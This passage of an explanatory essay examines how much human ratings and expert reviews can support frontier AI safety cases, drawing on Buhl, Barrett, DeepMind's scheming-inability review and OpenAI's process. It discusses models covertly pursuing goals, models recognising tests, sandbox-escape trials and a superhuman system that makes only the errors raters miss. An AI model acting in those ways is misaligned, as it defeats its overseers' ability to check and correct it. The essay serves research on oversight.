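The second claim depends heavily on the judges, which are models that imitate people. The developer must show that the people have only a limited systematic error and that the models imitate them faithfully. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic errors, such as a weakness for emotional appeals. They suggest running trial debates to gather evidence. In mathematics, the developer could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In fields without a known truth, it could at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and are free of known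 biases.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that judges may have undiscovered biases, and that it's unclear how low the systematic error has to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

Other safety cases are arguments that a model can't help people do serious harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a template for cyberattacks in which the main claims are that the model wouldn't make conventional attackers more capable in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. To support such claims, somebody has to judge whether the model's advice would work. They can test a cyberattack on an isolated network, but nobody should test instructions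 for a nerve agent, so a chemist may have to judge those by reading them. The dangerous mistake would be to see a fatal flaw in instructions that would work, and a chemist who knows only the standard method could easily make that mistake about an unfamiliar one.

Estimating the risk is harder still. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyberattack argument with seven components that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a decision-maker needs 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 97% confidence in each, confidence in the fragment is only 81%. Few people can reliably tell a 97% chance from a 99.3% chance, especially for events that have never happened.

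Such estimates are also hard to reproduce. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert estimates. A panel of models can give similar estimates each time, but they may all be wrong for the same reason.

### Reviewing the argument itself

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six outsiders did this, each working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. According to DeepMind, this would require both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that Gemini didn't have both.

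Some of the support for this argument was expert opinion, which the reviewers found weaker than DeepMind had described. DeepMind cited "expert consensus" for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the sources supported only the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of intuitive analogy.

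The reviewers also found counterexamples in two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a botched software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, but a decision-maker who took the labels at face value would have been more confident than the evidence allowed.

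OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that people also check training data by hand, alongside AI agents. By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

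OpenAI's process assumes that the dissenting colleague can find the serious flaws, and that the leaders can tell a good response from a plausible one. The second assumption gets weaker as AI writes more of the documents. In the past, people who could write a good safety case probably understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents may look coherent when nobody understands what is behind them. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have devised tests of these abilities but haven't tried them yet.

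### The weight of one approval

The weight of an approval depends on how much more often raters approve correct answers than wrong ones. This is its likelihood ratio:

P(approve | correct) / P(approve | wrong)

A rater's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct answers that raters approve divided by the share of incorrect answers they approve (the false positive rate). If the ratio is 1, the approval provides no evidence that the answer is correct, however confident the rater was.

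In the passage experiment from the section on training, the false positive rate was 41.0% before RLHF and 65.1% after it. We assume that raters approve 80% of correct answers, which is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, and that half of the answers they rate are correct.

| | False positive rate 41.0% | False positive rate 65.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.95 | 1.23 |
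| Chance of being correct after an approval | 66% | 55% |
| Chance of being correct after a rejection | 25% | 36% |

At the higher false positive rate, an approval is hardly better than no rating. Even if raters approved every correct answer instead of the assumed 80%, an approval would raise the chance that an answer is correct to only 61%, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false positive rate. For a single approval to raise that chance from 50% to 99.9%, raters who approve 80% of correct answers would need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

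In both columns, a rejection is more informative than an approval. A developer who reports only the share of approved answers therefore leaves out the more informative verdicts, or at least doesn't follow them up.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case weighed some of its evidence in a similar way, by asking whether each test result would be more likely if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. The two people who did this found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were not directly useful. Likelihood ratios are easier to estimate for ratings, because a developer can give raters hundreds of answers with gold labels and count how often each rating occurs with each label.

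### Reading 5,000 answers without an objection

Ratings with a known error rate can still be useful. In the example from the first section, a developer claims that its medical chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice less than once in a thousand answers, and doctors have read 5,000 answers without objecting. If 0.06% of answers were dangerous and the doctors caught every one, they would have a 95% chance of objecting at least once. The lack of objections therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.06%, which is within the claimed limit of 0.1%.

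If the doctors miss 41% of dangerous answers, the limit rises to 0.06% / 0.59, or about 0.10%, and the claim narrowly fails. If they miss 65.1%, it rises to 0.17%. The developer can make up for the misses by having the doctors read more answers, for a total of about 5,100 in the first case and 8,600 in the second. This is practical, but the developer has to know the miss rate to do it.

It also works only if the doctors have the same chance of catching each dangerous answer. If a third of the dangerous answers involve a drug interaction that none of them has heard of, they will miss that third no matter how many answers they read.

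### Why ten raters may be worth two

Developers often try to make up for unreliable raters by adding more of them. This works well if the raters make unrelated mistakes. Eleven independent approvals at the 41.0% false positive rate would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 99.9%. But raters who read the same fluent answer and lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes.

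Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err together. If each rating has a variance of σ², the average of n ratings has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent ratings has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so n correlated raters are worth m independent ones.

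| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of raters is worth more than two independent ones.

Unanimous approval can be even weaker evidence than the table suggests. Suppose ten raters all react to the same feature and give the same verdict on half of the answers, but judge the other half independently. The correlation between any two raters is then 0.5. With a false positive rate of 41.0%, ten approvals raise the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to 69%, only three points more than a single approval does. The gain is small because most of the wrong answers that all ten approve come from the half on which they always give the same verdict.

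The same problem affects OpenAI's vetoes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three leaders misses a fatal flaw in a safety case 41% of the time. All three will miss it 7% of the time if they judge independently, but 24% of the time if they share blind spots as the ten raters did. The leaders work for the same company and read the same document, so 24% may be closer to the truth. A dissent helps only if the dissenter sees something all three leaders would have missed.

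Buhl and colleagues' sketch also includes repeated checks. Before the agent's research paper leaves its sealed datacentre, a version of the model holds several debates on whether the paper is true, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each of five debates, it would pass all five only 0.03% of the time. But if it passes one debate because the judge has a blind spot, the same blind spot could let it pass all five.

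Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that raters share, even if they are otherwise independent. If each rater approves wrong answers 65.1% of the time, a majority of eleven independent raters will approve a wrong answer 85% of the time, because majority voting amplifies an error that most raters make. The majority also approves 99% of correct answers, but its approval raises the chance that an answer is correct to only 54%, slightly less than a single rater's approval does.

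Using more raters still has benefits. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations, based on ratings of toxicity and chatbot safety, in which one to five raters per item were often too few to make comparisons between models reproducible. Capturing the range of people's opinions generally took more than ten. But reproducible ratings can be wrong in the same way each time. When only the majority's verdict mattered, the budget was better spent on more items with a few raters each. For the medical chatbot, that means having the doctors read more answers rather than having more doctors read each answer.

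### Testing raters on planted errors

To measure the false positive rate, a developer needs answers it knows are wrong. The easiest way to get them is to plant errors in correct answers and mix the altered answers with ordinary ones, as in the fact-checking study where PhD students missed 28% to 47% of planted errors in their own fields.

The main difficulty is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. People can only plant errors they recognize, and the most worrying mistakes in a frontier model's answers are those nobody would think of planting. Suppose the doctors catch 90% of planted dosing errors but only 40% of the chatbot's own. If they object to none of 5,000 answers, the developer will use the 90% rate to calculate an upper limit of 0.07% on the error rate and conclude that the claim holds. The correct limit, based on the 40% rate, is 0.15%. The planted errors have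 made the safety case worse, because the developer might have been more cautious without them.

A developer could reduce this problem by testing raters on the model's own mistakes. It could pay specialists to examine a few hundred answers slowly, then show the answers containing mistakes to ordinary raters under ordinary conditions. If raters catch planted errors much more often than the model's own, the planted ones are too easy. The developer could also train a model to insert errors that raters miss, which would give a more pessimistic estimate. Both methods leave out errors that the specialists can't recognise.

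The overlap between two reviewers gives a rough idea of how many errors remain. If one finds 30 errors, another finds 20, and 12 are the same, the second reviewer has found 40% of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer has also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 50, and the two reviewers together have missed about 12. As with the journal reviewers in the section on experts, obvious errors inflate the overlap, so the true total is probably higher.

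### Fresh measurements, blind raters and specialists

A rater's accuracy has to be measured on the current model's answers. In the passage experiment, a developer who measured the false positive rate before RLHF and still used it afterwards would have thought an approved answer had a 66% chance of being correct, when the chance was 55%. But new gold labels take time, and models change quickly. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had found the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, unfit for release, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

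The reviewers of DeepMind's case raise a related problem. Google assumes in its Gemini documentation that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next scheduled test won't reach the critical capability level the alert is meant to warn of. But the developer is actively working to improve some of these abilities, such as situational awareness, because they make a product more useful. The reviewers want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For ratings, one such sign might be a sudden rise in approval without a rise in accuracy on questions with gold labels.

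Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, or whether a person did. If they approve an answer partly because they know the model has a good record, the developer may count the same evidence twice, since the safety case may already include that record. It's easy to hide the source of a short answer, although raters may recognise a model's style. Someone who reviews a whole safety case can't be kept from knowing the source, because they have to know which system the case covers.

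Those reviewers can at least be outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which is to have six people working inside the company for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, but readers will have to trust its judgment of the evidence they can't see.

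No one person is likely to have all the expertise a safety case requires. Buhl and colleagues' sketch alone draws on game theory, machine learning, computer security and the psychology of judges, so a developer would need specialists for each part. Each specialist could approve their own part and miss an error in how the parts fit together. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, an argument uses the same term in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim may be true as its own judge reads it, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone therefore has to check how the parts connect, while taking much of the specialists' work on trust. In the DeepMind review, two people each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work, which is a sensible compromise for a case that small.

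### Checks that don't rest on opinion

The strongest support for a rating is a check whose result doesn't depend on the rater's opinion, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. OpenAI tests its own barriers this way by having its strongest models try to break out of its training systems and reach the live internet, where a successful attempt shows that the barrier failed regardless of anyone's opinion.

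If no model succeeds at a test, people have to judge how much that means. The models may have tried the wrong methods, or they may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models notice that they are being tested. People must also judge whether a test measures the right thing. DeepMind's evaluations of stealth and situational awareness used proxy tasks, and a score on a proxy task cannot establish that severe harm requires those abilities. Objective checks are still very valuable because they leave people with fewer and usually easier questions.

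### When the system exceeds every judge

The argument that human judgment can support a safety case requires a limit on how often raters are wrong, and a way of using the system that tolerates that many errors. Buhl and colleagues consider an agent that works in an offline datacentre, which the company regularly resets, and that keeps training on judges' verdicts while in use. They assume that each remaining error does as much damage as possible, then argue that the agent can't make enough errors to cause an unacceptable outcome. They also suggest combining this argument with independent ones, such as tests of the system's behaviour, so that the case might be decent even if each argument has flaws. If two independent arguments each had a 10% chance of being unsound, there would be only a 1% chance that both were.

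Assistance may extend this approach to harder questions. Debate and AI critiques can break a long answer into pieces that people can judge, and in some experiments they made judges more accurate. A developer could measure the accuracy of assisted raters in the same way as that of unassisted raters. On this view, raters can still judge a model that produces better answers than they could, as long as their remaining errors are rare enough and don't all occur on the same kind of question.

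The opposing view is that once a system exceeds every available judge, its errors will be the ones raters miss. A false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers in a test. A system that can predict which errors raters will miss could make only those, whether it learned to do so from their approval or is deliberately working against them. If raters approve all of its wrong answers and 80% of its correct ones, approval lowers the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to 44%. Nobody would notice this from the ratings, because the approval rate would go up.

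No one could directly measure the errors that human raters miss, because the gold labels would have to come from judges who miss the same errors. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case sketch to a slightly superhuman system in a setting where a few errors do little damage, and say the argument fails where even a small number could cause great harm. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if the company followed them all, but doubts this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

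The two sides disagree mainly about whether people's accuracy on questions with known answers predicts their accuracy on questions without them. Researchers can test this to some extent by collecting ratings before the answer is known. For example, mathematicians could rate the proofs in OpenAI's unverified manuscripts now, with and without AI critiques, and researchers could check those ratings as formal proofs or refutations arrive. If the mathematicians accepted about the same share of wrong proofs as they do in established mathematics, the case for relying on raters whose accuracy has been measured on known answers would be much stronger, at least for mathematics.
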